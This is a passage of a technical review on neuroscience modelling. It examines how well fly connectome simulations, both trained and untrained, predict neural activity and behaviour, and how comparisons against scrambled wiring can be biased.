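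Trained models built only from data on which cell types connect, without the signs of those connections or the positions of the connected cells, made poor predictions overall. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save effort by mapping connections between cell types instead of individual cells.

The predictions also depended on information about cell types, though not on every distinction between them. Treating the four T4 subtypes as one type and the four T5 subtypes as another did not make the predictions worse. Reducing all the cell types to three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made them about as poor as those of models with random values.

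### Why sparse wiring helps

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a network can match another's wiring and task performance without matching its activity. Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch is less likely when each neuron has few connections, because there are fewer connection strengths to adjust and so fewer ways to do the task. In their fly network, only 604 of the 4,225 possible pairings of cell types connect.

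They tested the idea on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, with six layers of 128 neurons. Each neuron receives input from about 13 neurons in the previous layer if 10 per cent of the possible connections exist, and from about 102 if 80 per cent do. The researchers built a copy of each network with the same connections and signs but unknown strengths, trained it on the same digits, and compared corresponding neurons. The median correlation between their responses was 0.85 at 10 per cent connectivity and 0.38 at 80 per cent.

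When the copies also received estimates of the connection strengths that were off by up to half, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. A referee objected that this was unsurprising because the training penalised departures from those estimates. The fly network falls between the two cases, because synapse counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not across pairs.

More seriously, the same referee pointed out that swapping two neurons in a fully connected layer, along with all their connection strengths, doesn't change what the network does. A neuron in the copy could therefore differ from its counterpart even if both networks worked the same way. Sparse wiring makes neurons easier to tell apart, so some of the improvement may come from pairing neurons correctly rather than from the networks working more alike. The researchers replied that biologists can also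 identify real neurons by shape and gene expression, and they dropped the fully connected case from their results.

### Fifty models with different mechanisms

Even with sparse wiring and a suitable task, the 50 models did not agree on how the circuit works. When Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the models by the responses of their T4c cells, they found three groups:

| Direction that T4c prefers | Average error on the motion task |
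|---|---|
| Up, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The correct group and the group with the opposite preference differ by less than half of one per cent. In the correct group, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark, as in real flies. In the opposite group, which prefers downward motion, Mi4 responds to dark and Mi9 to light. Both cells inhibit T4c, but from opposite sides, so the swap reverses the direction in which a bright edge escapes inhibition.

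The task gives little reason to prefer one arrangement over another. The decoder learns what each cell's activity means, so it can use a T4c cell that signals downward motion as easily as one that signals upward motion. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* reports that even a mirror image of the connectome can do the task almost as well as the original.

A single recording showing that real T4c cells prefer upward motion is enough to rule out the other two groups of models, and the remaining models predict Mi4 and Mi9 correctly. But a referee called the need for such recordings a potentially serious limitation, because they may be hard to obtain in less familiar circuits.

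Lappalainen and colleagues suggested that task error could help choose between models when recordings are lacking. Among their 50 models, those that did better at the task tended to have more realistic T4 and T5 cells and inputs (correlation 0.60). Karaneen and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested this by training new sets of models under nominally identical conditions. The new models did about equally well at the task, but the groups with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings, and tiny differences could change which group had the lowest error. The correct group's narrow lead in the original study may therefore have been partly due to chance.

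In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) examined the 50 original models, which Lappalainen and colleagues had released under the name flyvis. Each model has eight subtypes of T4 and T5, which gives 400 preferred directions to check. Fewer than half of these, 190, were within 45 degrees of the direction measured in real flies, though this is well above the 100 or so expected from guessing. Lappalainen and colleagues had concentrated on their ten best models and on averages, which look better. In a similar test of the ten models that the released software ranks highest, 51 of 80 directions were correct.

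Dhawan then asked whether the models use the same cells to detect motion. Silencing the output of all T4 and T5 cells left 40 of the 50 models able to reproduce their normal response to no more than two of eight test clips. Two models still managed six. (The silencing also removed 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs, so the damage does not come only from the loss of signals within the fly circuit.)

In another test, Dhawan kept a core of 21 cell types, including photoreceptors, their early targets, T4 and T5, and added others one at a time to restore directional tuning in at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes. This succeeded within 15 additions in only 25 models. Mi1 appeared in all 25 successful sets, but most of the other additions varied from model to model. An explanation based on one trained model may therefore not apply to another model or to a fly.

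The models' overall behaviour gives even less reason to credit the wiring. Dhawan trained ordinary image-processing networks on the same film. The smallest networks had as many adjustable numbers as flyvis and its decoder combined. On a shared set of clips, always answering "no motion" gave an error of 1,209.6, ten flyvis models averaged 1,132.7, and the smallest ordinary networks averaged 1,098.7. The comparison is imperfect because the training differed, and some of the clips were probably in flyvis's training set, which would have helped flyvis.

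Both kinds of network also reproduced an illusion that flies experience, in which a moving pattern seems to reverse direction when its light and dark parts keep swapping. Neither kind reproduced a second illusion, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would signal motion in the direction flies turn, and would signal the opposite direction when the ramps were reversed, but none did both.

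### A wider survey of visual cells

Lappalainen and colleagues used recordings mostly from well-studied cells. Currier and Clandinin, who found connectome predictions good for orientation but poor for receptive field size, recorded from a broader sample of about 500 cells in the optic lobe. The flies watched random patterns of blue or ultraviolet light and a screen that flickered up to twice a second. Their preprint reported 91 cell types, but the version in *Cell* reports 43.

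For the main inputs to T4 and T5, the trained models had correctly predicted receptive fields with a radius of about 12 degrees for Tm3 and Tm4 and about 6 degrees for the others. But these inputs include only about ten cell types, so the result is not good evidence that training would fix the problem across the optic lobe.

Currier and Clandinin also found that a cell's strongest inputs tend to be more alike in what they respond to than chance would predict, and that they influence the cell disproportionately. This is encouraging for connectomics, because the maps record strong connections most reliably. It also suggests that modellers should not give every synapse equal weight. Flyvis can partly allow for this, because it fits a separate synapse strength for each pair of cell types.

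### If nobody knows the task

Training on motion added information that the connectome does not contain. In an early version of the paper's abstract, the researchers wrote that connectivity measurements alone were enough to predict neural activity. A referee pointed out that the method also required knowing what the circuit computes, and the researchers changed the sentence to refer to "a specified neural computation".

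Referees also asked how much depended on the choice of task. Lappalainen and colleagues trained another set of models to reproduce their input image rather than detect motion. These models predicted the cells' responses no better than models with random values. The researchers considered reproducing the image an unrealistic task for a fly, and it does not require comparing images over time. Still, the result shows that training on a visual task does not by itself improve the predictions.

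Someone studying an unfamiliar circuit would have to guess the task and know which cells receive the input and which carry the result. Here, the researchers knew that light enters at the photoreceptors, and they chose 34 cell types for the decoder. They could also check their technical choices against recordings, and they report, for example, that using shorter time steps in the simulation did not make the cells' responses more realistic.

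Even a correct task may be too narrow. The decoder relied most heavily on T4 cells, and the models predicted T4 better than T5. One referee suspected that training on a single task had made the network more accurate for some cells at the expense of others. The real optic lobe also processes colour and shape, and Lappalainen and colleagues expect that modelling the whole lobe would require many tasks.

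The number of unknowns is less of an obstacle. The researchers estimate that a similar model of the whole fly brain would have about 39,000, because the number depends on cell types and the connections between them, not on individual neurons. But it is hard to say what task to train such a model on. One could try several candidate tasks for a region and keep the one whose models best match a few recordings. One could not choose by task error instead, because a network may learn an irrelevant task perfectly well.

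The study therefore answers the missing-information argument better than the interpretation argument. Knowing the task replaced hundreds of physiological measurements, at least well enough to produce a short list of possible mechanisms. But the modellers had to specify what the circuit computes before they could use training to find out how it might do so.

The best test would be a prediction about cells whose role nobody knew. The models suggest that one such cell type, TmY3, detects motion without input from T4, T5 or any other known motion detector. Jakob Macke, who helped to lead the work, told The Transmitter that whether such cells really detect motion is "an empirical question". During peer review, the researchers said that unpublished recordings from Michael Reiser's laboratory hinted that TmY3 does respond to motion, but that the full picture was more complex.

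## Running a whole fly connectome without training

Lappalainen and colleagues could train their model because they knew what the circuit computes. Nobody can say what task a whole fly brain performs, so several groups have skipped training. They take the connections from a wiring map, give the neurons plausible properties, stimulate some cells and see which others respond. Nobody adjusts these simulations to produce the right answers, so their successes and failures are evidence about what information the wiring alone contains.

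### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of a fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. A neuron of this kind adds up its input as a voltage, v, which leaks back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts (mV). Its equations are

20 ms · dv/dt = −(v + 52 mV) + g

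5 ms · dg/dt = −g

where g is the input still acting on the neuron. When another neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

s · n · 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses between the two and s is their sign. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to rest and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds.

Every neuron has the same parameter values. The researchers took most of them from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons, and chose only the strength per synapse, 0.275 mV. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron used in feeding, to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. The trained model of the visual system had 734 adjustable parameters.

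Without input, every neuron stays silent. A single spike arriving through 10 synapses raises the voltage by at most 0.43 mV, so firing a resting neuron with one spike takes about 160 synapses. Fewer are enough if the spikes keep coming. With steady input through n synapses, g averages n × 0.275 mV × the firing rate × 0.005 seconds, which exceeds the necessary 7 mV when n times the rate in Hz is more than about 5,100. For example, 51 synapses from a neuron firing at 100 Hz would be enough.

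### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues used the sugar response to set the synapse strength, so that response is not a prediction. It does depend on the wiring, though. When they shuffled the connection weights, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations. The real test was whether the model could identify which other cells matter.

The researchers activated 106 types of cell in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, first in the simulation and then in living flies. They watched whether each fly lifted its proboscis, the mouthpart it extends to feed. The simulation predicted that 11 types would cause this movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 also caused it.

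Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model made a new prediction, that these neurons suppress MN9, though not completely when the sugar signal is strong. In experiments, activating Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution but did not stop them from responding to a strong one, which is consistent with the prediction.

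The simulation was also tested on a separate circuit, which controls grooming. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, sensory neurons there trigger cleaning movements, partly through a cell called aBN1. Two groups of these sensory neurons connect directly to aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The direct connections alone don't explain the difference. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three allowed the second group to activate it.

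Overall, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. This figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability, because 106 of the predictions came from the test of feeding cells, most of which do not move the proboscis. Always predicting no movement would have been right for 92 of the 106, compared with 101 for the simulation. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. A companion study, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) counts as further validation, used the model to identify separate circuits that make a walking fly halt in different situations.

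Some of the errors have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell. In the simulation, that other cell is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. A cell type called Usnea is also important in living flies but not in the simulation. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the cell, which suggests that Usnea acts partly through neuropeptides, which a wiring diagram omits.

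The predictions did not depend much on the strength of a synapse. When the researchers raised or lowered it by 30 per cent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy stayed between 85 and 88 per cent. Some results depended more on whether synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. When glutamate excited its targets instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation.

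### A walking rhythm from three neurons

The feeding predictions mostly concern whether a signal from some neurons reaches others. Walking needs a rhythm, and the rhythm in the lobster's stomach depends on cell properties that a connectome does not record. In The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), Bingni Brunton recalls that when a colleague proposed simulating the fly's nerve cord, she said it was "never going to work".

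*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs. The team used a version of the rate equation because some neurons in the nerve cord do not fire spikes. They drew each neuron's gain, threshold, maximum rate and time constant at random from plausible ranges, then repeated the simulation many times with new values. A result that appears in most of these runs does not depend on the exact values, though it may depend on the ranges.

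The lobster's AB neuron can burst by itself, but none of the simulated neurons could. Even so, steady stimulation of 37 of the 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain produced a clear rhythm in the leg motor neurons. DNg100 was among the most effective, and biologists already knew that it can make even a headless fly walk.

To find the source of the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and put back any whose removal stopped the rhythm. In 62 per cent of 1,024 attempts, they were left with the same three neurons, E1, E2 and I1. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2. E2 excites I1, which inhibits both E1 and E2. Activity builds up, shuts itself off after a delay, and builds up again once the inhibition fades. On a map of a different fly's nerve cord, most attempts ended with four neurons, which included E1 and E2 but a different inhibitory neuron.

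The simulation led to two predictions that the team confirmed in flies. Stimulating DNg100 more strongly made the legs step faster, and stimulating another descending neuron, DNb08, made them move rhythmically.

It is less certain that these three neurons set the rhythm in a living fly. According to The Transmitter, another team traced connections from neurons that make flies walk forwards, walk backwards or stop, and found a five-neuron circuit that includes only one of the three. The simulation also failed to coordinate the left and right legs, while the five-neuron circuit has connections that might do so. Either method could have missed part of the real circuit. The simulation still shows that the measured wiring can turn a steady command into a rhythm without special pacemaker cells.

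### Fifteen known pathways

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues extended this approach to a connected brain and nerve cord. Their network has 172,433 units and 11.75 million connections, all from one female fly. They kept every parameter at the value Shiu's team published, including the synapse strength, which that team had chosen for a map of a different fly.

They then stimulated 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew. Before each test, they wrote down the criteria for success. A pathway had to activate its target and produce the predicted effect, and that effect had to shrink by more than half when the network's wiring was scrambled. Scrambling gave each neuron different partners but kept its number of connections and their signs.

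| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar driving feeding; bitter suppressing it; two combinations of visual neurons triggering escape; two types of steering neuron; a grooming command |
| Passed in part or under altered conditions (4) | The escape neuron driving the jump muscle; another steering neuron; a forward-walking command; a backward-walking command |
| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs driving feeding; one type of visual neuron triggering escape by itself; two other visual pathways |

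The success with bitter taste is convincing because Minnick and colleagues had expected the simulation to fail. Most of the shortest routes from the bitter-sensing neurons to MN9 are excitatory, but the network as a whole suppressed feeding.

The sugar result is weaker. MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, and did not fire at all when they fired at 100 Hz. Shiu's team had tuned their model so that MN9 fired near its maximum rate when the sugar neurons fired at 100 Hz. The weaker response may be because maps differ in the proportion of real synapses they include. Kenyon cells, for example, average about 37 outgoing connections in this map and about 200 in an earlier one. A synapse strength chosen for one map may therefore be too low for another.

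Pathways generally activated their target if they supplied at least 2 per cent of its input synapses. LPLC2 visual neurons supply 6.5 per cent of the input to the escape circuit's giant fibres and drove them at 45 Hz. LC4 neurons supply 2.2 per cent. They failed the test because they had no effect when firing at 40 Hz, but they activated the giant fibres at 80 Hz and above. Seven pathways that supplied 0.03 per cent or less had no effect.

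This is a useful rule of thumb for deciding which predictions to trust, but the boundary is not precise. The strongest pathway that failed at every rate supplied 0.5 per cent of the input, so the limit for this model could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2 per cent. The limit should also be different for a target that receives many more or many fewer synapses than these targets did, because the neurons' equations depend on the number of synapses and how fast the sending cells fire, not on a pathway's share of the input.

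### A simulated fly looking for odours

Minnick and colleagues also connected the network to a simulated fly's body and placed it in nine arenas containing walls and a total of 32 odour sources. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, explored every arena. For comparison, they simulated flies with scrambled wiring and flies without the mushroom body, the brain's centre for learning about smells. They also simulated an animal that wandered at random and one that was given the location of every source.

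| Simulated animal | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95 per cent) |
| Knows where the sources are, but stops at walls | 29.00 |
| Scrambled wiring | 5.80 (18 per cent) |
| No mushroom body | 3.45 |
| Random walk | 2.20 |

In another test, they recorded the leg commands from every run with the measured wiring and replayed them in a fly that started facing 30 degrees to one side. Without feedback from its senses, this fly reached 2 per cent of the sources, while a fly that started facing the same way but could use its senses reached 94 per cent.

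The connectome's contribution to this navigation depends on the rules the researchers wrote by hand to link the network to the body. One rule converts odours and approaching objects into firing rates for the sensory neurons, and the other converts the network's output into movement. The stepping rhythm comes from the body model's controller, and the leg motor neurons only change the size of each leg's steps.

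The network does not decide which way an odour lies, either. The movement rule calculates this directly from the difference in odour between the left and right sides of the head. From the network it takes a single number, v, based on the neurons that carry the mushroom body's output. This number is the activity of the output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant. When v is positive, the rule multiplies the steps on the side with the stronger odour by

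1 − 0.8 · |e| · v

where e measures the difference in odour and lies between −1 and 1. Shorter steps on one side turn the fly towards that side. The rule never reduces steps below 30 per cent of their normal size.

With the measured wiring, v averages 1.41, so a strong odour difference shortens the steps to that minimum. With scrambled wiring, v is only 0.11, so the steps shorten by less than a tenth and the fly hardly turns. When the researchers fixed v at 1.44 in an arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached all three, while flies with scrambled wiring reached 2.55 on average. Flies without a mushroom body also reached all three when v was fixed at 0.7.

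A constant could therefore replace the mushroom body in this task. In the main experiment, the mushroom body's output was nearly constant anyway, averaging between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per 50-millisecond step in every run. The measured wiring carries signals from the smell receptors through several layers of cells and produces a balance in favour of approach. The scrambled wiring mostly fails to do this, but it fails because activity dies out and leaves the mushroom body almost silent, so the comparison is weak evidence about which details of the wiring matter.

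Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the connectome computes the turn. Their fixed rules avoid the problem with the digital sphinx of Tuthill and colleagues, which relied on a trained network. But a rule written by a person can supply part of a behaviour just as a learned one can. The replay result shows only that the task requires sensory feedback, which would be true with almost any controller.

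### Failures that point to missing information

Unlike a fitted model, an untrained model cannot compensate for a missing quantity by adjusting another, so its failures can help identify what the connectome lacks.

The clearest case is the escape jump. Approaching objects activated the simulated giant fibres, but the giant fibres did not activate the motor neurons for the jump. The map contains only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibres and these motor neurons, 0.5 per cent of the motor neurons' input. Gap junctions also connect these cells in real flies, but the map omits them. When the researchers added an artificial connection as strong as 104 synapses on each side, the motor neurons responded. At twice that strength, they fired once for every spike in the giant fibres.

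The smell pathway has a more complicated fault. In living flies, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells, which helps the fly to tell odours apart. In the simulation, it activated 68 per cent, and the most strongly activated cells were largely the same for different odours. One possible cause was APL, a neuron on each side of the brain that normally inhibits the Kenyon cells. The image classifier had predicted the wrong transmitter for APL, so in the simulation it excited them instead. But making APL inhibitory only reduced the proportion of active Kenyon cells to 42 per cent.

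The main cause is earlier in the pathway, in the antennal lobe, where signals from the smell receptors first arrive. The neurons that carry signals from there towards the Kenyon cells and a group of local neurons excite each other. In the simulation, this loop stays on after even a weak input ends, like the two-neuron switch described earlier. In real flies, much of the excitation from these local neurons passes through gap junctions, but the model treats all their chemical synapses as fully excitatory. When Minnick and colleagues reduced those synapses to 0.15 of their original strength, a typical odour activated 6.8 per cent of Kenyon cells.

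Another simulation, based on a different fly's brain, had the same fault. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026), the local neurons made the responses to all the odours nearly identical until Asis reversed the sign of 44 of these neurons. That left only 0.7 per cent of Kenyon cells active, so Asis also strengthened the connections onto them eightfold. The fault appeared with two separate maps, which suggests that it comes from how the models treat the local neurons rather than from a mistake in tracing them. But the repairs in the two simulations are quite different, and the wiring diagram does not show which is closer to the truth.

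The fault affects learning. A fly learns to avoid an odour when dopamine, released as a punishment signal, weakens synapses from active Kenyon cells. Minnick and colleagues added this rule, and after training their flies turned away from the odour. But flies that received the dopamine signal without any odour learned to turn away too, because their Kenyon cells were active all the time. Learning required the odour and the dopamine together only after the researchers weakened the local neurons' synapses.

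Activating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side, partly by shortening the steps of the legs there. In the silent simulation, it increased the activity of those legs' motor neurons, which turns the simulated body the other way. DNa02 and PFL3, another type of steering neuron, still count among the seven pathways that passed, because the criterion was more leg activity on the stimulated side. If the criterion had been the direction in which the body turns, only five would have passed.

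DNa02 probably steers by reducing ongoing activity, which a silent network lacks. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random background input at 2 Hz, DNa02 lowered the activity on its own side, but the effect fell just short of their threshold. The same input weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed, and at 20 Hz only the grooming command still worked. Giving all neurons the same level of background input is therefore a poor substitute for a living fly's ongoing activity.

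## Comparing the measured wiring with scrambled wiring

Much of the evidence that a connectome constrains function comes from models that work with the measured wiring and fail when their connections are scrambled. The argument is that the wiring must therefore matter. In Shiu's simulated fly brain, for example, the feeding response almost always disappeared when the team shuffled the connection weights. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that, among networks trained to move a simulated fly's body, the one with a fly's wiring learned faster than those with scrambled wiring.

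The argument works only if the wiring feature being tested is the only important difference between the two networks. But scrambling often changes other things too, and modellers often choose the rest of the model to suit the real wiring.

### What a scramble preserves

The most common way to scramble wiring, according to *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, is to repeatedly swap the targets of two connections. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, after the swap A connects to D and C connects to B. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs, but after enough swaps it has mostly different partners.

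The review *Null models in network neuroscience* describes a range of scrambled controls, from liberal ones, which preserve few properties of the real network, to conservative ones, which preserve many.

| Scramble | What it preserves | What it means if the real wiring does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | The number of neurons and connections | The wiring is not random, but the reason may be as simple as a few cells having many partners |
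| Target swaps | Also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, and often their signs | It matters which neurons connect |
| Target swaps within cell types | Also the number of connections between each pair of types | It matters which individual cells connect |
| Target swaps between neighbours | Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, and roughly where its partners are | The advantage does not come merely from the scramble's unrealistically long connections |

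Doing better than random placement therefore proves little. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* criticizes many studies for testing new models against weak controls like this.

The answer can also depend on which property of the network researchers measure. Therianos compared the simulated fly larva with 1,000 networks made by swapping the targets of its connections. The exact connections hardly affected one measure of how strongly the network amplifies activity, which was 1.325 with the real wiring, 1.309 on average after the swaps and 2.079 in a random network. But when a signal entered through only a few neurons, it stayed within a fifth of the real network, while it spread through two-thirds of a swapped network and all of the random one. The real wiring still confined activity more when the swaps also preserved the number of connections between each pair of cell classes.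 So in this simulation, the exact wiring affects where activity goes more than how strong it is.

### Scrambles that add a shortcut

Scrambling can also give a network something useful that the real one lacks. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) let simulated animals evolve for 600 generations while they searched for food. Some had a simplified version of a fly's wiring, and others had scrambled versions of it. By the end, the animals with standard scrambles were fitter than those with the unscrambled wiring.

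The reason was that standard scrambling created a shortcut from smell to movement. In the real wiring, only 0.012 per cent of the smell cells' output goes directly to the neurons that carry commands down to the nerve cord, and the typical route takes three synapses. Scrambling raised the direct share to more than 10 per cent.

Park then kept every connection from a sensory cell or onto a command neuron and scrambled only those in between. In the two versions of this test, average fitness differed from that of the real wiring by 0.002 and 0.074 units. Both differences were within the 0.10 limit Park had set for calling two wirings equivalent, though the second was only just within it. Adding shortcuts to the real wiring raised average fitness from 2.37 to 2.93 units. Rewiring the same kinds of connections without creating shortcuts left average fitness almost unchanged.

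These results don't show that a fly would be better off with scrambled wiring, because the simulated world rewarded quick reactions to smells and none of the animals evolved a detectable ability to learn about particular odours. Someone who had seen only the standard scrambles would have concluded that the fly's internal wiring was a handicap, when the difference came from its inputs and outputs.

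### Strengths change too

In a network whose connections differ in strength, target swaps are usually combined with a rule for reassigning the strengths. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, show how to separate the two effects. Let R be the real network's score, S the average score of the scrambles, and R′ the average score of the real wiring after its strengths have been reassigned by the same rule. Then

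R − S = (R′ − S) + (R − R′)

The first bracket measures the effect of the wiring, and the second measures the effect of which connection has which strength. The researchers applied this to 200 maps of the pathways between regions of adult human brains. As Nichele did with the worm, they trained only a small added network to read out the answers. The placement of strengths accounted for 28 to 75 per cent of the real networks' reported advantage, depending on the type of scramble, but the wiring still had a small effect.

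Modellers often try to make the comparison fair by rescaling every network so that its strongest feedback has the same value, but this can introduce another difference. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* that a scramble with weaker feedback then has all its connections multiplied by a larger number. In their tests on the worm's wiring, this multiplier was closely associated with how well the altered networks performed. Without rescaling, the networks would differ in feedback instead, so two networks that start with different feedback cannot be matched on both feedback and multiplier.

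### Three ways to choose the parameters

A connectome omits some quantities, so a modeller has to choose values for them in both the real and the scrambled networks. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu distinguishes three ways of choosing these values.

Under shared tuning, the modeller adjusts the parameters until the measured wiring works, then uses the same values for the scrambled wiring. Under separate tuning, the modeller finds the best values for each wiring. Under constrained tuning, the modeller also tunes each wiring separately, but may use only values consistent with physiological measurements.

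Studies commonly use the same parameters for the real and scrambled networks. Shiu's team tuned the synapse strength on the real wiring and kept that value when they shuffled the weights. Minnick and colleagues also used the same parameters for both networks.

This favours the real wiring even when it has no advantage. Suppose a modeller tries four sets of parameters on two equally good wirings:

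| Parameter set | Score with real wiring | Score with scrambled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both wirings average 0.7, and both have a best score of 0.9. But a modeller who keeps only the sets in which the real wiring scores at least 0.8 is left with sets 1 and 2. In those sets, the real wiring averages 0.9 and the scramble 0.7, a difference of 0.2 that comes entirely from the selection. Selecting sets by the scramble's score instead would give the scramble the same advantage.

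For two equally good wirings whose scores follow a bell curve, the expected size of the false advantage is

σ · (1 − ρ) · λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across parameter sets, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. λ is how many standard deviations above average the selected sets score, which is about 0.80 if the modeller keeps the best half of the sets and 1.75 if the modeller keeps only the best tenth. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false advantage would be 0.04 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

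Liu measured this bias with a placebo test, which labels one scramble "real" and compares it with other scrambles of the same kind. Any consistent advantage for the labelled scramble must come from the method. Shared tuning favoured the falsely labelled network in all six kinds of scramble, though in one the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The advantage was about 0.016 in models of the mushroom body and reached 0.18 in models of the compass, nearly half of the 0.42 advantage that the real wiring had shown over that kind of scramble.

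Separate tuning removes this bias, but it may produce parameters that no fly has. Constrained tuning comes closest to addressing the biological question, but it requires measurements that are often missing. Liu could use it for only one parameter of one circuit.

### Two claims that survived

The mushroom body model contains 5,177 Kenyon cells, 96 output neurons and 323 dopamine neurons, connected according to a fly's synapse counts. It learned whether each of 60 odours came with reward or punishment, and its score was the proportion of these associations it retained at the end. Liu tried 200 sets of values for seven unmeasured parameters.

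Some of the dopamine neurons signal reward and others punishment, and the two groups mostly connect to different output neurons. When Liu mixed the two groups' connections, memory got worse in every comparison. The real wiring's advantage was 0.22 with shared or constrained tuning and 0.40 with separate tuning. The mixed wiring did not clearly do better with any of the 200 parameter sets.

In the compass, the bump of activity that represents the fly's heading persisted in 42 per cent of 400 parameter sets with the real wiring. It persisted in 10 per cent when Liu shuffled the connections between the ring and one group of neurons that shift the bump, and in 5 per cent when Liu shuffled the outputs of the circuit's inhibitory neurons. It never persisted under either of two full rewirings. One of these preserved the number of connections between every pair of cell types, so it matters which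 individual cells connect, as the theory of ring attractors would predict. Swapping partners only between nearby neurons also worsened memory in every parameter set in which the real circuit held a bump.

These tests varied only six parameters, each shared by many neurons. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Md Ali Ashraf Yad and Nazifa Tabassum Nabila report that networks with thoroughly shuffled compass wiring could learn to hold a heading, but their activity formed a distorted loop instead of the round ring that the real wiring produced. The paper also describes an earlier study by Yad, in which the real wiring held a heading better than 24 of 30 networks made by target swaps. Wiring with no advantage would rank at least that high by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

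The two sets of results are compatible because scrambled wiring can hold a bump if the neurons are finely adjusted, while the real wiring can hold one with much coarser settings. The claim that a compass needs this wiring therefore assumes that a fly does not adjust each neuron so precisely.

### An advantage that reversed

Liu's third main test scrambled the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons, where the mushroom body stores memories. Kenyon cells come in three subtypes, and the test gave each cell the output connections of another, regardless of subtype.

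| How the parameters were chosen | Advantage of the real wiring |
|---|---|
| Shared tuning | +0.09 |
| Separate tuning | +0.09 |
| Constrained tuning | −0.09 |

The result depends on how many of the active Kenyon cells belong to the α′β′ subtype. In the model, the output connections of these cells are less useful for remembering odours than those of the other subtypes. The real wiring performs worse when more of these cells are active. Scrambling mixes the subtypes' outputs, so the scrambled wiring's performance hardly depends on which subtype is active.

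The α′β′ cells make up 17.7 per cent of Kenyon cells and are reportedly the most easily excited, so they should make up more than 17.7 per cent of the active ones. Constrained tuning allowed only values above this limit. The model with the real wiring learned well with only 26 of the 105 parameter sets that met the limit, so a modeller who tuned it until it worked would usually have chosen a value that the physiology rules out. Separate tuning also produced an unrealistic value, because it did not impose the limit. A second run with new parameter sets and new scrambles gave the same reversal, although few of its parameter sets both met the limit and produced good learning.

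Liu then used another team's recordings from living flies to estimate the actual share. A typical odour activated about 30 per cent of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of the 1,771 cells of the αβ subtype and 7 per cent of the 2,489 γ cells. The α′β′ share of active cells is therefore

(0.30 × 917) / (0.30 × 917 + 0.10 × 1,771 + 0.07 × 2,489) ≈ 0.44

With shares around this value, the model with the real wiring met the learning criterion in 1 of 120 parameter sets, and its memory was close to chance. The scrambled version met the criterion in 34 per cent of the sets.

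Living flies learn about odours with the real wiring. If the recordings reflect what happens during learning, some other part of the model must be making the real wiring perform worse than the shuffled one. The model may lack a form of inhibition that affects the subtypes differently, or represent incorrectly what some of the output neurons signal. The learning task may also differ from the conditions in which the other team made its recordings. Until someone finds the fault, comparing the two wirings in this model reveals little about the fly. Shared tuning would have hidden the problem, because it discards the parameter sets in which the real wiring fails.

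The reversal also concerns only the differences between subtypes. When Liu swapped connections among Kenyon cells of the same subtype, memory did not clearly change in 97 per cent of parameter sets, so even the positive result would not have shown that individual Kenyon cells' connections matter.

### A mirror image that should have passed

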